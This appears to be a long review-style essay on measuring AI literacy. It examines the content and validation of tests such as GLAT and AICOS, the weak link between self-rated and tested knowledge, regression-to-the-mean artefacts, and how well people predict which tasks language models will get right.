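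The most recent test, by Klein-Avraham and colleagues (2026), has 26 items and was given to a sample of 800 internet users in Israel. Verí explains that it crosses three kinds of knowledge (content, procedural and epistemic) with three domains (technology, user and society). Epistemic knowledge here means knowing how to interpret information an AI system has produced. People who scored higher on it trusted generative AI somewhat less. They may have noticed real weaknesses or underestimated the systems, and a trust questionnaire alone can't distinguish between the two.

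### How many of the questions are about what AI can do?

Jin and colleagues published GLAT's questions in full, so readers can sort the 20 in the final version by what a respondent has to know to answer them.

| What the respondent has to know | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and mechanisms | 7 | What a "token" is in a language model |
| How to use a tool well | 3 | What to do about a customer-service chatbot that gives outdated policies |
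| When to check an output | 2 | What to do next with an AI summary of a research paper |
| Ethics, law and privacy | 5 | What copyright means for a journalist who uses an AI-generated image |
| What systems can and cannot do | 3 | Which of four tasks generative AI performs very accurately |

Another reader might classify an item or two differently. For example, I counted the question about hiring software that repeats old biases under ethics, but it also concerns a limit of such software. Even on a generous count, no more than about a third of the test concerns what AI systems can do or how reliable they are, and only three questions address this directly. Someone could miss all three and still score 85 per cent. Scoring the three separately would not help much, because their reliability would be only about 0.38 by the formula for alpha given earlier, if they correlate with one another as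 strongly as the average pair of GLAT questions.

The three questions also name no product or date, so the right answer can depend on which system the respondent has in mind and when they take the test. The obvious answer to the first is that generative AI can write human-like text, and 90 per cent of the pilot sample chose it. One of the wrong options, diagnosing rare diseases, could become a second right answer as diagnostic systems improve. The second question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial trends accurately in real time. The developers' plan for the test lists "LLM knowledge cutoff" among the concepts to cover, so the intended answer is presumably "true", because the model's data may be out of date. That is right for a model on its own but wrong for many chatbots with web search. Another GLAT question is about how retrieval, a technique for looking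 things up before answering, improves a language model, and one option is that it supplies real-time data. A respondent who understands that has good reason to hesitate over the question about financial trends.

The third question will probably stay valid longer. It is about which feature would prove that AI did not make a video of a public figure, and the options are a familiar voice, a polished look, smooth transitions and "none of the above".

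By contrast, the question on what a large language model is tests knowledge of how the model works, which can be very different from knowledge of what the product can do. Only 27 per cent of the American students answered it correctly, barely more than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The textbook answer is that the model predicts the next word from the words before it. Another option is that it analyses and summarises large amounts of web content, which fairly describes what many people see their chatbot do. A student who chose that option does not know how the model works, but may know quite well what the product is good for.

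GLAT also includes a question on whether society should restrict what generative AI may produce, with two "yes" and two "no" options. Respondents gain or lose a mark partly for a political opinion, whichever option the answer key counts as correct.

Hornberger's test focuses even more heavily on concepts. Of its 28 items, 13 belong to the theme "How does AI work?" and only two to "What can AI do?". Those two are labelled "Superiority of AI" and "Superiority of humans", and the ten-item form keeps only the first. Counting the item on the capabilities of "weak AI" and the one on typical applications as well would give four at most. None of the six AICOS subscales is specifically about capabilities. They cover applying, creating, detecting and understanding AI, AI ethics, and generative AI. A typical factual question from the generative AI group is "What is a 'prompt'?"

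Where the published items or item labels allow a count, roughly one question in ten directly concerns what AI can do. This is partly because the tests follow the frameworks, which give little room to beliefs about AI's capabilities. Developers also want their tests to stay relevant as AI changes. In *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025) explain that after ChatGPT appeared, they reworded 12 items to make them more "immune" to technological change, and that the test concentrates on fundamental concepts for the same reason. That is sensible for a test of basic knowledge, but it tends to exclude the questions that would show whether someone's beliefs about AI are current, because those are the most likely to become outdated.

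The usual way of selecting items may have the same effect. Jin and colleagues dropped questions on which students with high total scores did not clearly outperform students with low ones. One of these was about which recording would be most useful for cloning a person's voice, such as an hour of conversation in a noisy place or 30 seconds of a presentation. About 72 per cent of the pilot students got it right, but their answers had little relation to their scores on the rest of the test. Finney and colleagues found the same and agreed with dropping it. Yet knowing how little audio a voice-cloning program needs could protect someone from a fraudulent phone call, whether or not they can define "zero-shot learning". When most of a test is about concepts, selecting items by their agreement with the total score favours more questions about concepts. The voice-cloning question may have been a poor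 one, but a developer could not tell from the statistic alone.

Developers can fairly reply that they set out to measure AI literacy, which is much broader than beliefs about what AI can and cannot do. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that AICOS covers only knowledge, that knowledge often has little to do with behaviour, and that some questions will need periodic revision. Jin and colleagues expect to update GLAT as students learn more. Within those limits, the tests rank groups reasonably well by their basic knowledge of AI. But Markus and colleagues also recommend AICOS for assessing employees' AI skills, and a manager could easily misread a high score as showing that an employee knows when to trust the company's chatbot.

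### Validation that proves less than it seems to

A recent scale for hospital staff has excellent statistics but very little evidence that high scorers know more about AI. *The Scale for AI Literacy in Health Care Workers* (Ang, 2026) presents 14 statements, which staff rate from 1 to 6, covering seven domains from "AI concept" to "continuous learning". Some of the preparation was careful, with 26 health workers reading the draft statements without the domain names and describing in their own words what they thought each group measured. The final scale had an alpha of 0.937 when tested on 425 employees of one healthcare provider in Singapore. Tavakol and Dennick suspect that items repeat one another when alpha is this high.

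To show that the scale measures AI literacy, Ang compared scores with three other answers from the same survey: whether people had had any AI training, how often they used AI at work, and how they rated their own AI literacy from "very low" to "very high". People with training, more frequent use or higher self-ratings also scored higher on the scale. But the self-rating question is nearly the same as the scale's 14 questions. The other two answers are only slightly better evidence, because people who have taken a workshop or use a chatbot every day have good reason to feel competent, whether or not they are. Ang did not test what the staff knew or watch them use a system, and describes the results as initial evidence that needs further validation in other settings.

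Markus and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of comparison. They counted the near absence of correlation between AICOS scores and self-rated AI literacy in the test's favour, reasoning that knowledge and confidence are different things. Each position makes sense for its own instrument, but a hospital that used both instruments would have two scores called "AI literacy", only one of which is supposed to rise with self-ratings.

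Developers also tend to overstate what a well-fitting model shows. Markus and colleagues treat good fit as confirmation that AICOS is suitable for measuring AI literacy. But they fitted one model in which all 51 questions reflect a single ability and another with six separate abilities, and both fitted well, scoring 0.980 and 0.985 on an index where 1 is perfect. Since the same answers are compatible with one ability or six, good fit is only weak evidence of what the abilities are.

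Some studies that use translated scales rely on even weaker evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* and *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation*, both about nurses in China, used a Chinese version of AILS and concluded that it had good structural validity. Both cite alpha and two checks that researchers make before a factor analysis: the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin value, which indicates whether the items have enough in common to make the analysis worthwhile, and Bartlett's test, which shows whether the items correlate at all. The "gavagai" questionnaire would probably have passed both checks. Neither can show that the Chinese statements form the same four groups as the originals, let alone that nurses understand them in the same way.

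Ceiling effects are easier to detect, but they can make a good course look useless. If most people get nearly everything right before the course, their scores have little room to rise. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average, which suits its purpose of finding students who need help. It is less suitable for telling a competent user from an expert.

### Comparing countries and languages

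A translated question can be harder than the original even when the translation is accurate, perhaps because a technical term is an everyday word in one language and a rare one in the other. In the item response model described earlier, if an item with a slope of 1 has a difficulty of 0 in German and 0.5 in English, a German student of average ability (θ = 0) has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, while a British student of the same ability has a 38 per cent chance. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. With enough such items, the wording alone will make one country appear more AI-literate than another.

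Lintner found Turkish, Persian and German versions of various scales, but no study that had directly tested any version against the original. Hornberger and colleagues have since done this for their own test. In December 2023 they gave it to 1,465 students, split almost evenly between Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They had changed four German items, partly to match the English better, and they checked for differential item functioning by country and gender. They concluded that the test is fair across all three countries, which makes it the strongest of these instruments for international comparison.

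German students scored higher than British and American students. The items work alike in the three countries, so wording probably doesn't explain the difference. But the German sample included more students of engineering and technology, so the result doesn't show that German students in general know more about AI. The evidence also covers only two languages and three wealthy Western countries. AICOS has norms only for German speakers, and the test by Klein-Avraham and colleagues has results only from Israel. Nobody can yet say whether a German who gets 8 of 12 on AICOS knows more or less than an Israeli who gets 17 of 26 on the other test.

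### Supervising systems that act

Verí mapped 20 instruments and families of instruments against four domains: knowledge and use, epistemic oversight (checking what AI claims), reliance, and the control of agents. Fourteen of the 20 cover knowledge and use strongly. Seventeen don't cover the control of agents at all, one has a single relevant item, and two cover it partially. The map has no separate column for capability beliefs, so GLAT and AICOS count as strong on "knowledge and use" even though they include little about what AI can do.

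The agent column refers to a demanding list of behaviours, including recognising that new evidence has invalidated a plan the person already approved, deciding whether to continue, go back to an earlier state or start again, and keeping several agents from interfering with one another's work. Verí found no validated instrument that tests individuals on the whole list, but acknowledges that one person did all the classifying, that the search for newer instruments was targeted, and that some existing instruments cover parts of the list. Verí also compiled the list, drawing partly on interviews with 17 software developers, and a shorter list might have left a smaller gap.

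Finney and colleagues added three questions about "agentic AI" to GLAT, written by staff at Auburn University. The students found them difficult: between 41 and 49 per cent answered each one correctly. Alpha was 0.73, which is respectable for such a short scale. But two of the questions are about how agentic AI differs from other AI, and the third is about identifying a key challenge of agentic AI. A student might get all three right after reading one article on the subject. An office worker who has learned from experience to check whether an agent really sent the invoices could still get all three wrong, because nobody in the office uses the word "agentic".

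The two instruments with partial coverage involve watching people work. One records how teams of humans and software agents prepare, act and adjust during a game. The other, by Bogart and colleagues (2025), is a scenario for trainees in a US Navy robotics programme, designed to resemble the job. It revealed more about the trainees' applied AI literacy than the generic tests the programme had also tried, but it suits only that job and has no norms to compare other workers against.

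## Do people who say they understand AI do better on tests?

People who rate their own understanding of AI highly do only slightly better on tests of it than people who rate it low, and in the largest studies the difference is close to zero. Yet most of the evidence on what some professions know about AI comes from self-ratings. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians and AI, covers 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge, 66 of which relied on self-ratings.

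Researchers can check self-ratings by giving the same people a questionnaire and a test and calculating the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight-line prediction is no better than guessing the average. Few researchers have made this comparison for AI literacy.

### Three studies of German-speaking adults

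Koch and colleagues gave 120 adults in Germany the full MAILS questionnaire and Hornberger's multiple-choice test in November 2023. The correlation between self-rated AI literacy and test scores was 0.21. If both scores are normally distributed, about 57 of every 100 people whose self-ratings are above the median will score above the median on the test, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.03 to 0.38.

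The subscale on knowing and understanding AI should match the test most closely, but its correlation with test scores was 0.25, little higher than the total score's. Self-rated ability to create AI had almost no correlation with test scores (0.02). The highest correlation, 0.41, was for emotion regulation, which includes controlling frustration while working with AI. Koch and colleagues suggest that people who manage their emotions well find it easier to learn. That may be true, but the result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the questionnaire to find out who knows most about AI.

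The other two studies found even weaker correlations. Markus and colleagues gave 514 adults the AICOS test and the ten-item MAILS, and the scores correlated at 0.04, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.42). For the short test, AICOS-S, the correlation was 0.05 in a study of 2,131 people.

Koch and colleagues predicted a substantial correlation and counted 0.21 as confirmation. Markus and colleagues predicted a correlation no higher than 0.20 and counted 0.04 in their test's favour. Astrid Carolus and Carolin Wienrich co-wrote both papers. It's reasonable to change a prediction as evidence comes in, but the later prediction undercuts the earlier paper. If what people think they know has little to do with what they know, MAILS should not be read as a measure of knowledge.

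Self-ratings do agree with other self-ratings. In another sample of 149 people, nearly all from the UK, Koch and colleagues found that the MAILS literacy score correlated at 0.85 with the total score on a different self-report scale. This agreement is not evidence that both scales measure knowledge.

### What the pooled estimate can support

Verí combined the three German-language results into a single correlation of 0.055, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. The method converts each correlation r to z = atanh(r), which has a sampling variance of about 1/(N − 3) in a study of N people. It then averages the z values, giving larger studies more weight, and converts the average back to a correlation.

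That interval is wide for a combined sample of 2,765 people because three studies give very little information about how much results vary between studies. A simpler formula, which makes less allowance for this, gives an interval from 0.018 to 0.092. Whether we can conclude that there is any relationship therefore depends on the choice of formula. Both intervals rule out anything stronger than a weak relationship, but only for people and questionnaires like those in the three studies.

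All three studies come from one research programme, used a version of MAILS and recruited German speakers. The low correlation could be partly due to a peculiarity of MAILS, which a confidence interval would not account for. Verí also identified other studies that might have qualified but did not finish extracting their figures.

The largest study, AICOS-S, also has a reporting problem. It carries 77 per cent of the weight in the pooled estimate, and its developers report a correlation of 0.05 with a p-value of 0.11. With 2,131 people, the p-value should be about 0.02. Verí could not resolve the discrepancy and kept the reported correlation and the full sample size. A correlation of 0.05 has a p-value of 0.11 in a sample of about 1,000, so perhaps only half the participants answered both instruments. In that case, the pooled estimate would rise only slightly, to about 0.06, if studies are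 weighted by sample size. A misprinted correlation would matter more. Without AICOS-S, the estimate is 0.107, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to be useful.

Much smaller studies can't answer this question. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.39 between students' self-ratings and their scores on five questions, and suggests that students may overestimate their abilities. But the p-value of about 0.21 implies that only a dozen or so students took part, and with so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to modestly positive.

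### Teachers who answered matched questions

The best evidence from outside the German programme comes from Taiwan. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a self-report questionnaire and a test for schoolteachers and trainee teachers, both based on the four aspects of AI literacy that Ng and colleagues proposed. The 25 test questions describe classroom situations. One asks which of four tasks about a video game would best suit a chatbot with a high "temperature", a setting that makes its replies more varied. The questionnaire's statements are more general, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices."

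In February 2025, 358 people took the test, and 288 of them also rated themselves. Zhang and colleagues dropped items that performed poorly, which left 18 test questions in three groups and 13 self-report statements in four. All 12 correlations between a group of questions and a group of statements were positive but weak.

| Self-rating | Tested conceptual understanding | Tested capability evaluation | Tested practical and ethical use |
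|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Use | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Evaluation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Ethics | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Self-rated evaluation and tested capability evaluation, the pair closest to capability beliefs, correlated at only 0.10. Adding the average of the 12 correlations to the three German results raises Verí's estimate to 0.079. Verí treats this only as a check, because an average across different topics is not a correlation between total scores.

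Zhang and colleagues then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores. It produced six groups.

| Teachers | Self-ratings | Test scores | How Zhang and colleagues interpret the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | High | Lower | Overestimation |
| 59 | Low | Near average | Underestimation |
| 40 | Moderately high | High | Alignment |
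| 37 | Near average | Near average | Little discrepancy |
| 62 | Near average | Near average | Little discrepancy |
| 47 | Average | Relatively strong | Balanced |

The last group could equally count as underestimating itself, which would raise the number of underestimators from 59 to 106. More importantly, "high" and "low" are relative to the other teachers. The study can't show whether teachers as a whole think too highly of themselves, because agreement on a 1-to-5 scale and the number of correct answers have no unit in common. The groups also add little to what the weak correlations already show, since many people will be high on one score and low on the other when the two are almost unrelated.

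The paper is inconsistent about which teachers overestimate themselves. According to its results section, only the 186 teachers with some prior AI literacy education included overestimators, 75 of whom rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. The discussion section, however, describes overestimation as milder among these teachers than among those without such education, and concludes that prior education goes with more balanced self-assessment. But among the other 102 teachers, the group closest to overestimating was 33 teachers with a gap that the results section describes as only modest.

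The head counts also conflict. The percentages for all 358 respondents imply that about 144 had prior AI literacy education, but the 288 in the analysis supposedly include 186 who had. The overall correlations don't depend on this split, but the study is poor evidence on whether education makes self-ratings more accurate.

### Could poor measurement be hiding a stronger relationship?

Lucky guesses, misread questions and careless answers all add random error to scores, and random error weakens correlations. The usual correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

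corrected r = r / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the self-rating)

AICOS-S has a reliability of 0.71. If the self-ratings have a reliability of 0.90, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.05 / √(0.71 × 0.90), or about 0.06. The correction produces similarly small increases in the other studies.

| Comparison | Reported r | Test reliability | Self-rating reliability | Corrected r |
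|---|---|---|---|---|
| AICOS-S and short MAILS | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.06 |
| AICOS and short MAILS | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Hornberger's test and full MAILS | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.24 |
| Taiwanese teachers, evaluation | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Taiwanese teachers, concepts | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Random error could reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to 0.05 only if both reliabilities were around 0.10. The figures in the table are mostly alphas, which don't account for changes in a person's answers from one day to the next, so the real reliabilities may be somewhat lower, but they are very unlikely to be as low as 0.10.

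A narrow range of scores can also hide a relationship. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Koch's sample, with an average age of 29, and the Taiwanese teachers may have had fairly similar levels of knowledge. But this is a poor explanation for the AICOS result. In the same 514 people, AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with questions from other tests, so they varied enough to detect a relationship. Even if the general population varied twice as much as the AICOS-S sample, the standard correction would raise the correlation of 0.05 only to 0.10.

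A more serious possibility is that the questionnaires and tests cover different things. On the scoring sheet by Koch and colleagues, only four of the ten items in the short MAILS count towards AI literacy. The rest cover creating AI, learning, solving problems, resisting persuasion and managing emotions. If researchers compare the total score with a knowledge test, they are using a questionnaire that is mostly about other things. But the full MAILS has a separate literacy score, and that score correlated at only 0.21.

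The Taiwanese study allows a rough check of this explanation. If mismatched content were the main problem, self-ratings should agree better with test questions on the same theme than with questions on other themes. Four pairs of self-rated and tested themes match: concepts with concepts, evaluation with evaluation, and both use and ethics with practical and ethical use. Their average correlation is 0.14, compared with 0.15 for the other eight pairs, so agreement was no better when the themes matched.

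Still, self-rating items and test items can share a theme but measure different things. A teacher might be right that she is skilled at using AI for her daily work without knowing what "temperature" means. To see whether self-ratings capture that kind of skill, researchers would have to compare them with practical performance. The GLAT developers' chart-reading study of 83 students comes closest. GLAT scores predicted how well the students did with a chatbot's help, but Verí notes that the coefficient for their self-rated ChatGPT literacy was negative and not statistically significant. The sample is too small to show that self-ratings can't predict performance, but the result doesn't support the idea that they capture a practical skill that tests miss.

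People may also compare themselves with different groups. A programmer who answers "I know a lot about AI" may be thinking of colleagues who build it, while a retired shopkeeper may be thinking of friends who have never tried it. Finney and colleagues cite a result that fits this explanation, in which American students scored lower on Hornberger's test than German and British students but reported higher confidence in their ability with AI. *AILIS 1.0* (2025) similarly found that library science students, especially first-years, did worse than working professionals but were more confident. First-years may not have met many experts yet.

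On its own, however, this explanation would require implausibly large differences between groups. Suppose everyone knows exactly how far they are above or below their own group's average, and rates themselves accordingly. If half the variation in knowledge lies within groups, the overall correlation between self-ratings and knowledge would be √0.5, or about 0.71. For the correlation to be as low as 0.05, only 0.25% of the variation could lie within groups. In the AICOS study, people with a computing background scored less than half a standard deviation above everyone else, so most of the variation was within groups. Different standards of comparison could lower the correlation further if better-informed groups also judge themselves more harshly. Researchers could test this by calculating the correlation separately for each occupation, or by asking people to compare themselves with a specific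 group.

These problems may well add up, so the true relationship between confidence and knowledge could plausibly be two or three times as strong as 0.05, and stronger still in some groups, such as the Taiwanese teachers. Even then, it would be far too weak for an employer to use self-ratings to decide who needs no training.

### Why low scorers can look overconfident

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may reflect biases such as the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that people who are worst at something overestimate themselves most because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. The usual evidence is a graph that divides people into four groups by test score and compares each group's average self-rating with its average score. The lowest group appears to overestimate itself greatly and the highest to underestimate itself.

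The same graph can appear even if low scorers are no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. Suppose self-ratings and test scores correlate at 0.05, and an analyst converts both to percentiles. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about the 12th percentile on the test but about the 48th on self-ratings. The highest-scoring quarter will average about the 88th on the test and the 52nd on self-ratings. This pattern comes from grouping people by one score and then looking at another that is nearly unrelated to it.

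This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme score on one measure to be closer to average on another. It happens whenever a test measures ability with some error, even if people know their own ability perfectly. The median score on AICOS-S is 8 out of 12. If the mean is also about 8, then with a reliability of 0.71 someone who scores 4 has an expected true score of 8 + 0.71 × (4 − 8), or about 5.2, because low scorers tend to have been unlucky. Someone who scores 11 has an expected true score of about 10.1. If both people report their true level, the first will appear overconfident and the second too modest.

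If overconfidence is measured by subtracting people's test scores from their self-ratings, bad luck on the test both lowers a person's score and raises their measured overconfidence. The two will therefore correlate negatively whatever people believe about themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) avoids difference scores for this reason. It uses data from PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills in which people take an assessment and then judge how well they did. The survey doesn't ask about AI, but the method would carry over. The paper uses regression to predict self-ratings from test scores, then adds other characteristics, such as age or education. Older people count as more confident only if they rate themselves higher than younger people with the same test score.

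Regression removes the built-in correlation, but it doesn't make the test more reliable. If one group knows more than another, adjusting for a noisy test score removes only part of that difference, and the better-informed group will look overconfident when it isn't. Testing the same people twice helps because the analyst can then estimate how much of each score is luck.

Researchers can test the Dunning-Kruger claim itself by checking whether self-ratings follow test scores less closely among low scorers than among high scorers. To find out whether people overestimate themselves in absolute terms, they also need self-ratings in the same units as the test, such as answers to "How many of these 12 questions do you think you answered correctly?" rather than ratings of "I understand AI" from 0 to 10.

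### What self-ratings are good for

Self-ratings are the natural way to measure how people feel about AI and about using it. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* surveyed 1,482 students and found that those with higher self-rated AI literacy were more confident in using AI (r = 0.51) and less anxious about it (r = −0.43). The correlation with confidence is partly due to similar questions being used to measure both, but the one with anxiety could be useful to a nursing school, because a student who knows a lot but dreads using the hospital's system needs different help from one who is relaxed but ill-informed.

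Self-ratings also seem to rise with experience. In the German sample, self-rated literacy correlated with test scores at only 0.21, but Koch and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.49 with how much people said they used AI and at 0.42 with how much they said they had been learning about it. This may be why confidence is a poor guide to knowledge, since daily use doesn't necessarily teach people how a chatbot works or where it fails.

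Questions about habits may be more informative than questions about ability. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale (Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 13 self-report items on verifying AI's output, wanting to understand it and reflecting on its use. People with higher scores were more accurate at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. People may find it easier to report whether they check sources than to judge how well they understand AI, since they only have to remember what they do and report it honestly.

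Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by labelling scores as self-rated or tested. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety*, a study of physiotherapy students that used a Turkish version of AILS, tells readers to interpret its scores as perceived competence rather than tested knowledge. Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults*, using a 31-question test of "objective AI literacy" and a separate item on how much people thought they knew.

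Using both self-ratings and test scores is particularly helpful for evaluating a course. If participants' self-ratings rise but their test scores don't, the course has probably made them more confident without teaching them much of what the test covers. Self-ratings alone would make such a course look successful.

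## Can people predict which tasks an AI system will get right?

The most direct way to measure people's beliefs about an AI system's capabilities is to compare their predictions with its actual performance. In a prediction task, people forecast whether the system will succeed on specific items, and researchers then run the system on those items and score the forecasts. AI literacy tests rarely include questions of this kind. In the experiments so far, people have often done only slightly better than chance, although their scores depend heavily on which items the researchers choose.

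### Running a prediction task

Suppose an investigator wants to know how well teachers understand their school's chatbot. She picks thirty tasks that teachers bring to it, such as proofs, lesson plans and page references, and decides what will count as success on each. The teachers read each task exactly as it will be given to the chatbot and estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the chatbot will succeed. The investigator then runs the chatbot on every task, using a version and settings fixed beforehand, and compares the results with the teachers' forecasts.

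Small changes in the wording of a request can change whether an AI system gets a task right. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, give the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the user types the same sum with a plus sign. They tested 15 natural phrasings of each kind of task on 32 models. Larger models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to phrasing, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

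*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) treats performance on each question as a success rate because a model's answers vary from run to run. If a chatbot solves a proof in six runs out of ten, a teacher who predicts a 60 per cent chance of success is exactly right, whether or not the chatbot solves it on a particular run.

### Bias, calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Bias is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, so a positive bias means the person overestimates the system. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the system succeeds. If someone is well calibrated, the system succeeds on about 70 per cent of the tasks they give a 70 per cent chance. To measure calibration error, researchers group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more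 weight.

Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks a system will get right from those it will get wrong. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number:

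Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, which *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) treats as the score of an uninformative forecast.

Now suppose a system succeeds on six tasks out of ten, and two people have forecast the results.

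| | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 60% for every task | 90% for the six successes, 30% for the four failures |
| Bias | 0 | +6 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 18 points |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.042 |

A's Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24, and B's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.042. A survey that asked only "What share of these tasks will the system get right?" would rank A above B, since A's answer would be exactly right and B's 6 points too high. But B could perfectly sort the tasks the system will get right from the ones it will get wrong, which A cannot do at all. Measuring calibration alone is not enough either, because A is also better calibrated than B.

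The Brier score rewards honest predictions. If someone believes the chance of success is q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Researchers can therefore pay people based on their scores without tempting them to exaggerate.

The Brier score is a poor way to compare results across systems. Someone who knows only a system's overall success rate, s, and gives it as their prediction for every task will get an average score of s(1 − s). That is 0.24 for a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time but less than 0.05 for one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time. As systems improve, people's Brier scores can therefore improve even if people are no better at telling which tasks a system will get right. A fairer comparison is how far each person's score falls below s(1 − s).

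### How people generalise from one answer to another

People usually form expectations of a chatbot by seeing how it handles a few questions and guessing how it would handle others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern of inference the human generalization function. For any two questions, this function gives a person's belief about whether a model will answer one correctly after seeing how it answered the other.

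Vafa and colleagues drew 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. After passing two comprehension checks, each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions.

For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 responses. The data are good for studying how people generalise, but this selection makes generalising look more common than it is.

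People generalised consistently enough that BERT could predict which new pairs of questions would change their beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a simple method that used only whether the model had got the first question right. According to BERT's predictions, a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's belief than a right one (46 per cent against 32 per cent). A mistake in chemistry made people doubt the model on human metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom had no effect on beliefs about arithmetic. Difficulty seemed to matter too. A right answer to an easy question about colours did little to raise people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, while a wrong answer lowered them.

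### Why a stronger model can be worse in use

These inferences can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. The weaker model can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user reasonably concludes that it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the stronger model will get a third of them wrong, while the weaker model will answer all its arithmetic questions correctly.

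Vafa and colleagues also prove that this can happen with almost any two models, even if one can answer every question the other can and more. The proof assumes that people choose the worst possible questions for the stronger model, so it doesn't show how common the reversal is.

The evidence that it happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, on 500 sampled pairs of questions. For a user who will rely on any answer that is at least 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1 against Alpaca's 0.466. For a cautious user who insists on 99 per cent, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people thought GPT-4 was about 62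 per cent likely to be right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61 per cent, a difference that may be due to chance.

The order also depended on the scoring formula. Under another formula that Vafa and colleagues tried, GPT-4 was the best of the eight for a user who insists on 95 per cent and the worst for one who insists on 99. The survey also described models without naming them, and the comparison used BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The comparison would be more convincing if people had forecast each model's performance directly.

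### Is what is hard for people also hard for AI?

When people lack better information, they tend to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics survey. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent right and the average person 67 per cent, but a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' forecasts of ChatGPT's success fell by about 3 points. Participants also lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than a hard one.

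Zhou and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since models failed more often on the tasks that people expected to be hard. The range of difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Their addition problems ranged from one digit to a hundred digits, while the problems in the other study all came from school mathematics. Human difficulty may be a good guide to model failures when tasks vary very widely in difficulty, but nearly useless within a narrow range.

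Even when tasks vary widely in difficulty, predicting an AI system's performance from how hard the tasks are for humans can make people too confident about easy ones. Zhou and colleagues found that models still made mistakes on the simplest tasks in most domains, and that no model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60 per cent of them right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly at tasks of medium or high difficulty. Someone who used human difficulty to predict these models' results would have distinguished reasonably well between successes and failures, but would have greatly overestimated how often the models got easy tasks right.

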